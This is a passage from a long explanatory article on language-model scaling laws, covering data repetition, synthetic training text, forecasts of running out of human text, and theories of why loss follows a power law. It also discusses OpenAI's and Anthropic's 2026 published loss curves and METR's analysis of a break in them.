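The order of repeats and the type of text also matter at the same token counts. Training on one portion of the text several times in a row before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spacing the repeats out. Repetition also did more harm with program code than with books. After 16 passes, the loss of a small model trained on code was 0.16 above its lowest, while the loss of one trained on books had not risen.

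Chai and Xiong trained models of at most 2 billion parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards, and used no weight decay or dropout. Weight decay discourages memorization by shrinking every parameter slightly at each update, so leaving it out probably made repetition look more harmful than it has to be.

### Training methods for limited data

Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut the repetition penalty by about 70 percent but raised the loss of models trained on their text only once. The stronger setting helps when compute is plentiful but text is scarce. It lowered perplexity from 23.13 to 20.34 with 250 million unique tokens and 10¹⁹ operations, and from 18.16 to 16.63 with 500 million tokens and 3 × 10¹⁹ operations.

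Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens of text. With standard training, the lowest loss they reached by tuning the model size and the number of passes over the text was 3.75, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. When they also tuned weight decay for each size, up to 30 times the usual value, the loss kept falling as the model grew, toward an estimated limit of 3.43. Ensembling, which averages the predictions of separately trained models, lowered the estimated limit to 3.17 for infinitely many, infinitely large models.

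Nobody can train either of those limiting models, so the measured results deserve more weight. The best single model with 1.4 billion parameters matched what the standard recipe would reach with 2.1 times the text, and an ensemble of five such models matched 3.75 times the text. An ensemble takes more compute to run, but compressing it into a single model keeps most of its advantage. Eight 300-million-parameter models generated text, and one new model of the same size, trained on that text mixed with the original, reached a loss of 3.36, against 3.57 for the best model of that size trained directly. On three question-answering benchmarks, the best ensemble beat the best model without the stronger weight decay by 9 percent on average.

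A method that needs fewer resources is to vary how each word splits into tokens, so that the model sees a slightly different sequence on every pass. Chai and Xiong found that this lowered the loss by 0.154 bits per byte at 16 passes over the data but raised it at four or fewer.

### Rephrased and generated text

Language models can also generate training text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model rewrite web pages as clean encyclopedic prose or as questions and answers, and write textbook chapters from scratch. They trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on different data mixtures and scored them on a fixed set of English texts.

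Rewritten text alone was no better than the raw web pages, and textbooks alone were clearly worse. A mixture of one third rewritten text and two thirds web text did best. At the larger data budgets, it reached the same loss as web text alone with a fifth to a tenth of the training. The difference in loss is small, since by the refitted 2022 formula, five times as much data at 100 billion tokens lowers the loss by about 0.09.

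Some theorists had predicted "model collapse", a decline in quality when models train on other models' output. Kang and colleagues saw no sign of it with rewritten text, though their textbook mixtures showed some of the predicted pattern. Each model trained on one generation of machine text, so the results do not cover repeated rounds of training on model output.

DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, reported in *BeyondWeb* (2025) that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 60 percent ordinary web text and 40 percent text rephrased by the company averaged 63.7 percent on 14 benchmarks. The same model trained only on the web text averaged 56.6 percent, and training on the mixture reached that score with 7.7 times fewer tokens. Some of the gain must come from page selection, since the company rephrased pages it had already picked for quality, while the baseline text had little filtering.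 The mixture's lead over a strong rival synthetic dataset was 2.6 points. The company also found that having a model continue existing web pages improved accuracy only slightly more than repeating them.

### Whether better data makes the curve steeper

Rephrasing, ensembling and weight decay may all lower the loss without changing how fast it falls as data grows. Kim and colleagues found that, from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, the reducible loss fell with data at an exponent of 0.23 to 0.24 under all three of their training recipes, with estimated floors between 1.89 and 1.96. A better recipe would then have the same effect as multiplying the amount of text by a fixed factor at every scale, about 5 for the ensembles. Four corpus sizes are few for fitting three constants, so the agreement is encouraging but not precise.

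The best-known argument that data selection can do more comes from image recognition. In *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022), Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues showed in a mathematical model of learning that discarding the least informative examples can make the error fall faster than any power law in the number of examples kept. They also observed faster-than-power-law improvement in image classifiers. To sustain this, a developer has to discard a growing share of the collection, so the collection must grow faster than the number of examples kept. Selection of this kind therefore saves compute but doesn't help much when the data is running out.

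Evidence for language models is thinner. Lovelace and colleagues fitted the 2022 formula to models trained on FineWeb, a filtered web collection, and on FineWeb-Edu, a much more strictly filtered version:

| Fitted constant | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Size exponent | 0.300 | 0.362 |
| Data exponent | 0.427 | 0.459 |
| Floor | 1.84 | 1.69 |

Both exponents are higher for the stricter collection. Along the compute-optimal path, a tenfold increase in compute would cut the reducible loss by 37 percent instead of 33. This is weak evidence of a steeper curve, and the constants in such fits can offset one another, as the dispute over the 2022 formula's floor showed. Educational text may also be easier to predict, which would lower the floor without any model having learned more.

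In the fits by Kang and colleagues, every mixture with synthetic text also had a lower estimated floor than raw web text, although all the models were tested on the same passages. Part of each fitted floor must therefore come from what the training text failed to teach, as with the 2020 fits for mathematics problems.

Subramanyam and Chen (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added a data-quality score to the 2022 formula and tested it by mixing measured amounts of noise into the training data. Moderate noise did little damage, and higher-quality data substantially reduced the model size needed.

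Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity-Aware Data Scaling Law*, used the perplexity of the training text as the measure of quality. They studied continued pretraining, in which a finished general model trains further on a specialty, here medical papers. The starting model first scores each candidate text. Low perplexity suggests that the model already knows the material, and very high perplexity suggests noise. Their formula is

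*L* = *E* + *D*c / (*Q* × *D*^*α*),

where *Q* depends on the mean and the variance of those perplexities, and *D*c is a fitted constant. The two interact: a wide spread helps when the average perplexity is low and hurts when it is high. The best subsets lie at a moderate average. The team fitted the formula to 90 percent of their subsets, and it closely predicted the loss on the rest, for models with 0.6 and 14 billion parameters.

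The formula multiplies the power of *D* by *Q* and assumes that *Q* does not change the exponent. With an exponent of 0.35, doubling *Q* by choosing better text has the same effect as using about seven times as much text. Because the exponent is fixed by assumption, the formula can't test whether selection steepens the curve. It also covers only one specialty and models that had already finished pretraining, so it may not apply to training from scratch.

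### How much text is left

Muennighoff and colleagues cite a forecast by Villalobos and colleagues, researchers at Epoch AI, that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues widened the forecast to all public text written by people, which they estimated at roughly 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected training sets to reach that size between 2026 and 2032.

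A rough calculation shows where such dates come from. If compute grows fourfold a year and developers split it evenly between model size and data, the number of training tokens doubles every year. Starting from the 15 trillion tokens Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024, training sets would reach 300 trillion tokens after 4.3 doublings, in 2028. The low end of the range gives early 2027 and the high end 2030. New text hardly changes these dates, since *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that web data grows only about linearly.

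Developers continued past 2024, when the best English text was projected to run out, by training on a wider range of text. DatologyAI's *BeyondWeb* describes a 7-trillion-token training set for a model with only 4.5 billion parameters, and a public collection of rephrased text with 1.5 trillion tokens. It also lists Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose makers report using rephrased text or gaining from it. Companies also license text from publishers and online forums, and some hold private text, which the 300 trillion estimate leaves out. The leading developers rarely disclose how much they use from these sources, so outsiders can't tell how close a 2026 training set comes to the limit. One forum commenter, in *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, guesses that text is already somewhat short for 2026 compute and will be much shorter by 2028 to 2030.

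Repeating data only postpones the date. Four passes over the same text provide two doublings, enough for about two years at the assumed pace, and the experiments suggest that this raises loss by around 1 percent. Two more doublings would require 16 passes in total, and at that point the experiments show serious damage unless the training recipe changes.

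## Theories of why loss follows a power law

Kaplan and colleagues fitted their power laws without a theory, but researchers have since proposed several mechanisms that would produce a power law. Each relates the exponent to a property of the text or the model that researchers could, in principle, measure independently. They describe only the reducible loss, so the irreducible loss must be estimated separately.

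### The dimension of the data

Imagine covering a curved surface with flat tiles. Smaller tiles follow the curve more closely, but the job takes more of them. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, apply this idea to neural networks, with parameters in the role of tiles. In a space of *d* dimensions, *N* tiles have sides proportional to *N*^(−1/*d*). A flat tile misses the curved surface by an amount proportional to the square of its side, and the loss grows as the square of the miss. The reducible loss is therefore proportional to the fourth power of the side:

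*L* ∝ *N*^(−4/*d*).

Covering the same space with tiles half as wide takes 4 times as many tiles in two dimensions and about a million times as many in twenty. The relevant *d* is much smaller than the number of dimensions in the raw input, because a network condenses its input into the features that help it predict. This *d*, called the intrinsic dimension, is the number of independent directions in which those features vary.

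To test the formula, Sharma and Kaplan generated data with a random network that had between 2 and 19 inputs, and trained other networks of many sizes to imitate it. They measured *d* separately, from the distances between neighboring points in the trained networks' last layer, and found that it was almost exactly equal to 4 divided by the measured exponent. When they built the target by adding two separate functions, one of three inputs and one of six, the exponent depended only on the six-input function, as the theory predicts.

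The result for language was much weaker. The 2020 size exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but the measured dimension in a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters was above 90. Sharma and Kaplan point out that 4/*d* is only a minimum for the exponent, since a function with special structure is easier to approximate, so their result is consistent with the theory but does not confirm it. Subtracting a floor from the loss makes the match worse, because the refitted 2022 formula has a size exponent of 0.348, which implies a dimension of only 11 or 12. Within a single passage of 1,024 tokens, the measured dimension was about 7, so a single dimension may not describe text.

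*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extends the argument to data. As the training set grows, the distance from any new case to its nearest training example shrinks in proportion to *D*^(−1/*d*), so the data exponent is also proportional to 1/*d*. On artificial data the exponents matched 4/*d*, but on real images the relation was less clear.

They distinguish this case from training a small model of fixed size on ever more data. The small model's loss approaches the lowest that a model of its size can reach, and the remaining gap shrinks as 1/*D*. Kaplan and colleagues had built the same 1/*D* into their joint formula. Experiments on several datasets and network types agreed closely with this exponent of 1. Although steep, the exponent describes only how quickly the loss approaches the limit set by the model's size.

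If the dimension theory is right, the power law for text should hold over a wide range of model sizes, because that range grows exponentially with *d*. The power law ends when the loss reaches the floor, but it could become shallower before then. Sharma and Kaplan suggest that the data may be shaped like a pancake, with a thin direction that only very large models can resolve. Once a model is large enough to resolve that direction, *d* rises and the exponent falls. An architecture that found a representation with a smaller *d* would have a steeper curve. The theory is hard to refute for language because a reliable measurement of *d* well below 4 divided by the exponent would refute it, but a larger *d* would not.

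### Skills in order of frequency

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) supposes that predicting text requires many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta. In this theory, a model either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. The paper also assumes that how often the skills are useful follows a power law, so that the skill at rank *k* helps with a share of tokens proportional to *k*^(−(*α*+1)).

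After a model has learned the first *n* skills, its reducible loss comes from the tokens that need a skill further down the list. Adding up their frequencies gives a reducible loss proportional to *n*^(−*α*). The exponents for model size and data follow from what limits *n*:

- If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to *N*, and the size exponent is *α*.
- If a model must see a skill in use some fixed number of times to learn it, *n* grows as *D*^(1/(*α*+1)), and the data exponent is *α*/(*α*+1).

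The team tested the mechanism on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, each of which was to determine whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law with *α* = 0.4. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, at different points for different subtasks, while the average loss fell smoothly. The exponents agreed only roughly with the theory, which predicts 0.29 for training steps, where the team measured about 0.45.

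For language, they measured the loss of seven models from EleutherAI's Pythia family. The six smallest gave a size exponent of 0.083. They left out the largest, with 6.4 billion parameters, because it did not fit the same power law. All seven had trained on about 300 billion tokens, so a shortage of data may be the reason. They then took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and grouped them by which parameters training would adjust to predict them better. Many groups made sense as skills, such as continuing a numbered sequence. If the theory holds, the sizes of the groups should fall with rank at a slope of −1.083 on a log-log plot. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

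This is a weak test because a slope between −1.04 and −1.44 allows size exponents from 0.04 to 0.44. Halving the reducible loss takes about 30 million times the parameters at an exponent of 0.04 and 5 times at 0.44. The range also includes both the 0.083 measured without a floor and the 0.348 from the refitted 2022 formula. On the artificial task, where the team knew the true slope was −1.4, the same grouping method gave about −1.1.

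The relation between the two exponents is easier to check, because the theory requires the data exponent to be the smaller one:

| Fit | Size exponent | Data exponent predicted from it | Data exponent measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 joint formula | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.103 |
| 2022 formula, as published | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 2022 formula, refitted in 2024 | 0.348 | 0.26 | 0.366 |

Michaud and colleagues saw slight support for the theory in the published 2022 exponents, but judged the overall evidence too messy to settle the question. The correction to the 2022 fit has since removed that support. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) likewise concludes that the theory predicts the size exponent well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps.

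Under this theory, the power law continues as long as there are more skills to learn. It steepens if rare skills are rarer than the power law implies, and becomes shallower if they are more common. But the theory does not explain why the frequencies follow a power law. Its riskiest assumption, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge, is that everything a model learns comes in discrete units. On most tokens, the Pythia models improved at several sizes rather than just one. They suggest that these tokens need many skills, but a smooth process would produce the same pattern. Training each size several times would help, because sudden improvements that disappeared when the runs were averaged would count against the theory.

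### From the statistics of language to the exponent

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* predicts the data exponent from two measurements of the text itself, without using the learning curve that it sets out to explain. The derivation has four steps:

1. **Context reduces uncertainty.** Let *H*ₙ be the loss of an ideal predictor that sees the previous *n* tokens. The team assumes that *H*ₙ falls toward a limit *H*∞ as a power law, so that *H*ₙ − *H*∞ ∝ *n*^(−*γ*).
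2. **Distant clues are faint.** For every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, the team counts how often one follows the other exactly *n* places later and subtracts the rate expected by chance. The strongest pattern in the resulting table weakens with distance as *n*^(−*β*).
3. **More data reveals fainter clues.** Counts from *D* tokens contain random error proportional to 1/√*D*. A pattern at distance *n* stands out from the error only when *D* exceeds an amount proportional to *n*^(2*β*). So *D* tokens let a model use context up to a horizon *n** ∝ *D*^(1/(2*β*)).
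4. **The horizon sets the loss.** If a model quickly learns to use everything within its horizon, its loss is close to that of an ideal predictor with *n** tokens of context. Putting the horizon into the formula for uncertainty gives

*L* − *H*∞ ∝ *D*^(−*γ*/(2*β*)).

The team measured *γ* = 0.265 and *β* = 0.94 for WikiText-103, the Wikipedia collection that DeepMind used to compare Chinchilla and Gopher. With these values, ten times as much data makes the horizon 3.4 times as long and cuts the reducible loss by 28 percent.

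The condition in the fourth step matters because, if a model learns slowly from context within its horizon, that slower rate sets the exponent. The team checked the condition on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, the loss approached its limit faster than the overall learning curve fell, as the derivation requires.

They then trained transformers on different amounts of each text and compared the slopes. The measured range depends on how many points the fit includes:

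| Text | *γ* | *β* | Predicted data exponent | Measured data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.172 to 0.198 | 0.149 to 0.195 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.116 to 0.166 | 0.132 to 0.169 |

A more detailed test plots loss against data separately for each context length *n*. The curves differ because predictions from long contexts need more data before they improve. If the derivation is right, dividing *D* by *n*^(2*β*) and multiplying the loss by *n*^*γ* should make the curves coincide. On WikiText they roughly do, for models with windows of 128 and 512 tokens.

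The team judged the match by eye. On WikiText it became visibly worse when *β* moved outside 0.78 to 1.10 or *γ* outside 0.23 to 0.30, but combinations within those ranges give data exponents anywhere from 0.10 to 0.19. The collapse covers only short contexts, because the largest datasets gave a horizon of a few tens of tokens, and on WikiText the curves for contexts beyond 32 tokens hardly bend. The central estimate of *γ* for WikiText comes from only three points. For a Llama-style model on TinyStories, the curves collapse best with *β* around 0.65, which would imply a data exponent of 0.25, but the measured loss still follows the predicted 0.185.

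Another difficulty is that the derivation concerns the loss above the floor, *H*∞, but the team fitted its power laws to the total loss. This matters little if *H*∞ is small compared with the losses in the experiment, but nobody has established that it is. The agreement is still impressive for a formula with no adjustable constants, but it is between total-loss slopes over a limited range.

The derivation predicts that the power law continues as long as uncertainty and correlations keep falling at the same rates and the horizon stays well inside the model's context window. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found some evidence for the first condition at much longer distances. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, they report that in many kinds of text uncertainty kept falling as the context grew to at least 10,000 characters.

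The condition on correlations already fails on WikiText, where correlations fall at one rate up to about 32 tokens and at another beyond that. By the formula, a thousand times more data would lengthen the horizon about 40-fold, well past the point where the rate changes. The exponent should then change too, and the curve would steepen if correlations fade more slowly at long distances and flatten if they fade faster. A different architecture might also do better than the formula. In a toy model of hierarchical data, convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position, learned from less data than the theory allows. The theory would be refuted for transformers if large, well-trained ones showed a different exponent on some text from the one that text's *γ* and *β* predict.

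### How unpredictable English is

In 1951 Claude Shannon measured the unpredictability of English by having people guess a text letter by letter. People need fewer guesses when the text is more predictable, so the number of guesses gives upper and lower bounds on the entropy. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) gives Shannon's bounds as 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. It also reports that Cover and King had people gamble on the next letter of the same text in 1978 and got an upper bound of 1.25. In *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, Mahoney simulated the guessing game with computer models of known entropy and concluded that the true value is 1.1 or less.

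At the Pile's rate of 0.293 GPT-2 tokens per byte, and with one byte per character, one bit per character equals a loss of about 2.36 per token:

| Estimate | Bits per character | Loss per token |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon, lower bound | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Shannon, upper bound | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Cover and King, upper bound | 1.25 | 3.0 |
| Mahoney | 1.1 or less | 2.6 or less |

The conversion is rough, partly because Shannon's readers guessed only letters and spaces, while a language model also has to predict capitals, punctuation and numbers. Even so, the upper bounds are clearly out of date as a guide to what models can reach, since the largest GPT-3 model scored 0.718 bits per byte on the Pile in 2020. Any predictor's score is an upper bound on the entropy of the text it predicts, so better models can lower the bound but can't show how far below it the true value lies. Shannon's lower bound is also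 uncertain, because it holds only if people rank the possible next letters as well as an ideal predictor would.

English also has no single entropy, because some kinds of writing are more predictable than others. The fitted floors in the 2022 formula, 1.69 and 1.82, convert to 0.72 and 0.77 bits per character, which is inside Shannon's range, but they are specific to DeepMind's text and tokenizer. A measured floor also depends on context length, because a model that sees 1,024 tokens cannot get below the uncertainty that remains after 1,024 tokens. The results of Scheibner and colleagues suggest that longer contexts would lower the floor, but it is hard to determine by how much, because the noise in such measurements at long contexts is about 0.02 bits per character, according to *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026).

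### Several formulas for one curve

As with the 2017 word-level fit, a power law with a floor can look almost the same as one without. On logarithmic axes, the slope of the total loss equals the exponent of the reducible loss multiplied by the reducible share of the total, so a higher floor with a larger exponent can give the same slope. All three curves below have a slope of 0.05 at the reference run, and the other columns give their losses at other amounts of compute:

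| Floor | Exponent | One tenth | Reference run | 10 times | 1,000 times | 1 million times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 2.24 | 2.00 | 1.78 | 1.42 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 2.26 | 2.00 | 1.79 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.20 | 2.29 | 2.00 | 1.82 | 1.63 | 1.53 |

From one tenth to ten times the reference run's compute, the first two rows differ by at most 0.015, less than the difference Kaplan and colleagues saw between repeated runs. At a million times the compute, they differ by 0.25. Experiments over a wider range help to tell them apart, provided the runs at both ends are well tuned.

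Different mechanisms can also account for similar exponents. Yizhou Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, traces part of the loss to superposition, in which a model's layers store many more features than they have room to keep separate. The features interfere with one another, and the resulting loss falls in inverse proportion to the layers' width. The number of parameters, *N*, grows roughly as depth times width squared, so if width and depth grow together, this part of the loss falls as *N*^(−1/3). That is close to the size exponent of 0.348 in the refitted 2022 formula, which the skills theory matches with *α* = 0.348.

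Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, concludes that fitting a power law cannot identify the mechanism behind it and that researchers should treat the law as a "local empirical model". It holds for one family of architectures, data mixtures and training methods, within the range tested. It can stop holding when a new bottleneck appears, for example when good data runs out or the context length changes. Zhao advises fitting the formula to smaller runs, predicting a larger run left out of the fit, and checking whether the errors are random or all in the same direction.

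## The loss record of successive commercial models

Zhao advises fitting a formula to small runs and then predicting a larger run that the fit left out. OpenAI did this when it built GPT-4. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it trained smaller models by the same methods with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute and fitted a power law to their final losses. It then extended the power law to GPT-4's compute, and GPT-4's loss matched the prediction. OpenAI measured the losses on code from its internal codebase, which it had kept out of the training data.

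The GPT-4 result comes close to a controlled experiment, because the recipe stayed the same while the scale changed. It is good evidence that a loss curve can hold across several orders of magnitude at commercial scale, but it comes from one large run at one company. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, training data or compute, and its chart gives the compute of the smaller models only as a fraction of GPT-4's. The vertical axis covers a several-fold range of losses, so a 2 percent prediction error would be hard to see, although at the 2020 exponent it would correspond to a third of the compute.

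OpenAI has published no forecast of this kind for its later models. Outsiders instead have news reports, product announcements and, since November 2026, two charts of loss against time.

### The slowdown reports of 2024

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some employees said Orion was not reliably better at tasks such as coding, and the article attributed the smaller improvement partly to a shortage of fresh, high-quality text. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company that year, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on social media that "there is no wall".

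None of these reports gave a loss, so they are hard to use as evidence about scaling laws. A model can disappoint its makers because its loss is higher than predicted for that much compute, either because the scaling curve bent or because the training run was botched. It can also disappoint them when its loss is exactly as predicted but the model is less useful than they had hoped at that loss. The articles often mentioned scaling laws without making clear which of these had happened.

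OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Altman called it a "giant, expensive model" and warned that it would not top the benchmarks. The company charged 30 times as much per input token as for GPT-4o, its standard model at the time, and withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer service that July.

In a conversation OpenAI published in April 2025, members of the GPT-4.5 team said they had aimed for ten times GPT-4's effective compute, a measure that counts better methods as well as more computation. They said the loss had continued to scale predictably, and that learning more from limited data had become a harder problem than finding compute. If so, GPT-4.5, codenamed Orion, disappointed people even though its loss fell as predicted. The team had an obvious interest in saying this, and it published no numbers that would let anyone check.

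### What OpenAI published in 2026

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models going back to GPT-3.5. A base model is what pretraining produces, before further training turns it into an assistant. Companies rarely release such figures, and Pachocki acknowledged that publishing them would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. The test set is again code that OpenAI wrote for its own use.

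The main values appear in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a summary of the announcement. The last column shows the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model gave to the correct next token, calculated from its loss.

| Base model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
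| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |

These losses on code are less than half of those in the experiments on web text. Code is more predictable than prose because it has fixed keywords and recurring variable names, so the gap doesn't measure how much better the newer models are.

According to Don't Worry About the Vase's reading of the chart, loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The exception in that period was GPT-4.5, which scored about the same as GPT-5.5, a model from 2026. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and was much lower for GPT-6.2 than for GPT-5.2. It was lower still for a model that OpenAI has not released.

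OpenAI could change model size, training text and training recipe all at once between models, so the chart is no substitute for an experiment. Another problem is that its horizontal axis shows release dates, which depend on product decisions as much as on research. A company may follow a huge model with a smaller one that it can afford to serve to hundreds of millions of people, so loss could stay level or even rise from one release to the next even if every model fell exactly on its scaling curve.

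A chart of this kind may leave out runs that failed or that the company shelved. Several products can also share a single base model, so they add several points to the chart but provide only one test of pretraining. A run of similar losses might therefore mean that OpenAI repeatedly tried and failed to lower the loss, or that it spent those years improving the later stages of training on base models it already had.

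### METR's two lines

METR, a research organization that evaluates what AI systems can do, fitted the same data with two straight lines joined at a break. Cotra and Denain put the break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's unreleased model out of the fit.

The first of those lines makes early progress look steadier than it was. It falls by 0.022 a year, or about 0.07 over the roughly three years between GPT-3.5 and the break. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08, so nearly all of the early improvement came at the very start.

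The ratio of seven is also less certain than either slope. Two joined lines have four adjustable numbers, and there are only about a dozen points to fit. The ratio divides by the early slope, which is so small that slight changes in it change the ratio a lot. If the later slope stays at 0.156, an early slope of 0.039 gives a ratio of 4, and one of 0.016 gives a ratio of about 10. METR has widened its estimate to between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The break is clear at either end of that range.

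What makes the break surprising is its direction. By METR's reasoning, standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. When compute grows by a steady multiple every year, a power law cuts the loss by a steady percentage of a shrinking number. Take a loss of 0.90, compute that grows fourfold a year and the 2020 exponent of 0.050:

1. Each year multiplies the loss by 4^(−0.050), or 0.933.
2. The loss falls by 0.060 in the first year, 0.056 in the second and 0.052 in the third.
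3. If part of the loss is irreducible, only the rest shrinks, and the yearly cuts dwindle faster.

Neither half of OpenAI's record looks like this. By the same exponent, a fall of 0.022 a year from 0.90 corresponds to compute growing about 1.6 times a year, and a fall of 0.156 corresponds to about 45 times a year. No company's compute grows 45-fold a year. Something besides a steady increase in scale on a fixed recipe must have contributed, and the candidates are a backlog of unused compute, better training methods or data, and a flaw in the measurement. (The exponent comes from web text and may not suit code, so 45 is only a rough indication.)

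More data would narrow the choice of explanations. The most useful would be the loss that OpenAI forecast for each large run from its smaller ones, as it did for GPT-4. A loss below the forecast would point to a real change in the curve, whereas a loss that matched it would mean that the company had only moved along the curve faster. The next most useful would be each model's training compute, which Raschka asked for, followed closely by model sizes and a list of which products share a base model.

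### Anthropic's curve

Twelve days after OpenAI published its loss curve, Anthropic published one in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan was first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. His post shows Anthropic's curve beside OpenAI's, and the loss falls over time in both.

According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the speedup was less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat until 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

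Companies use different test data, so neither their losses nor the slopes of those losses can be compared directly. If two companies each cut their loss by 10 percent in a year, one starting at 0.9 and the other at 2.0, the first reports a fall of 0.09 and the second a fall of 0.20. Percentages are somewhat safer to compare, but they still depend on how much of each text is inherently unpredictable, and the companies may also split text into tokens differently.

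Only the shapes of the two curves can be compared. A sharp break in early 2026 should appear in both at about the same time if its cause affected the whole field, such as AI systems speeding up research everywhere, and only in OpenAI's if the cause was specific to OpenAI. One curve has a strong break and the other a weak one, so the evidence falls between these two cases. As with OpenAI's chart, the horizontal axis is time, so the curve can't separate the effects of compute and method.

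### Whether the break is an artifact

The doubts about OpenAI's chart concern the tokenizer, the size of the test set and the choice of code as the test text. These would not all skew the results in the same direction.

The tokenizer that OpenAI adopted with GPT-4o has about twice the vocabulary of the old one, and the chart may not correct for the switch. Suppose the new tokenizer needs 5 percent fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, so the total loss is spread over fewer tokens. A model exactly as good as GPT-4 would then have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91, a difference larger than two years of the early decline in METR's fit. An uncorrected switch could therefore have hidden progress in 2024 and made the flat stretch look flatter than it was. It can't have caused the fall in 2026, because the switch happened almost two years earlier. If the chart is uncorrected, then, the ratio between the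 two slopes shrinks but the recent slope doesn't change.

OpenAI concedes that the held-out set is small, as Don't Worry About the Vase notes. This matters less for comparisons between models, because they all predict the same text. An unusually hard file raises every model's loss. Small gaps are still unreliable with so little text, so the scores are a poor basis for ranking the models in the flat stretch. Sampling noise is a much less likely explanation for a drop of more than 0.1 spread over several successive models.

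The more damaging objection comes from Toby Ord, who worries that the shape of the graph is a measurement artifact. Developers have increasingly emphasized code, and a model trained on a larger share of code will predict code better. Its loss on OpenAI's codebase would fall even if it used no more compute and learned nothing new about anything else. Raschka, who takes the chart as good news for pretraining, unintentionally lends this some support when he suggests that future gains may come partly from working out how much code to include in the training data.

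Ivanov tested whether the choice of text matters, using 19 open-weight models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured their losses on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, all written after the models' training data ended, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. The losses on the three mixtures correlated strongly, and his main result, about how fast models improve at a given loss, hardly changed with the mixture. He concluded that Ord's objection doesn't matter much.

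This check is useful but doesn't fully answer Ord's objection. When model sizes differ by a factor of more than 100, big models will predict everything better than small ones, and that alone produces a strong correlation. Ord is concerned about drift of 0.1 or 0.2 within one company's models over a few years. The overall correlation could stay strong despite a shift of that size on code alone. The models are also not OpenAI's. OpenAI could easily test this directly by scoring the same 13 models on recent prose and plotting the two curves side by side.

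The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, gives another reason to take the objection seriously, because it has no matching break in early 2026. If OpenAI's base models had suddenly become much better at everything, the index would probably show some sign of it. But the index measures finished models, whose abilities depend on much besides pretraining, and METR researchers have proposed that the mismatch instead has to do with how well models use long answers.

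Mowshowitz doubts that the break is an artifact but allows that it might be, which seems about right. The tokenizer and the small sample cannot explain the 2026 fall. A growing share of code in the training text could explain some of it, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much.

### Catching up after two years

A simpler explanation is that the measurements are accurate. Commenting on METR's analysis in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years, a failure gw calls common knowledge. According to gw, OpenAI's researchers kept finding improvements during that time and its data centers kept growing. Around March 2026, it finished a model code-named Spud, which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described as two years of research bearing fruit at once. The date is very close to METR's break.

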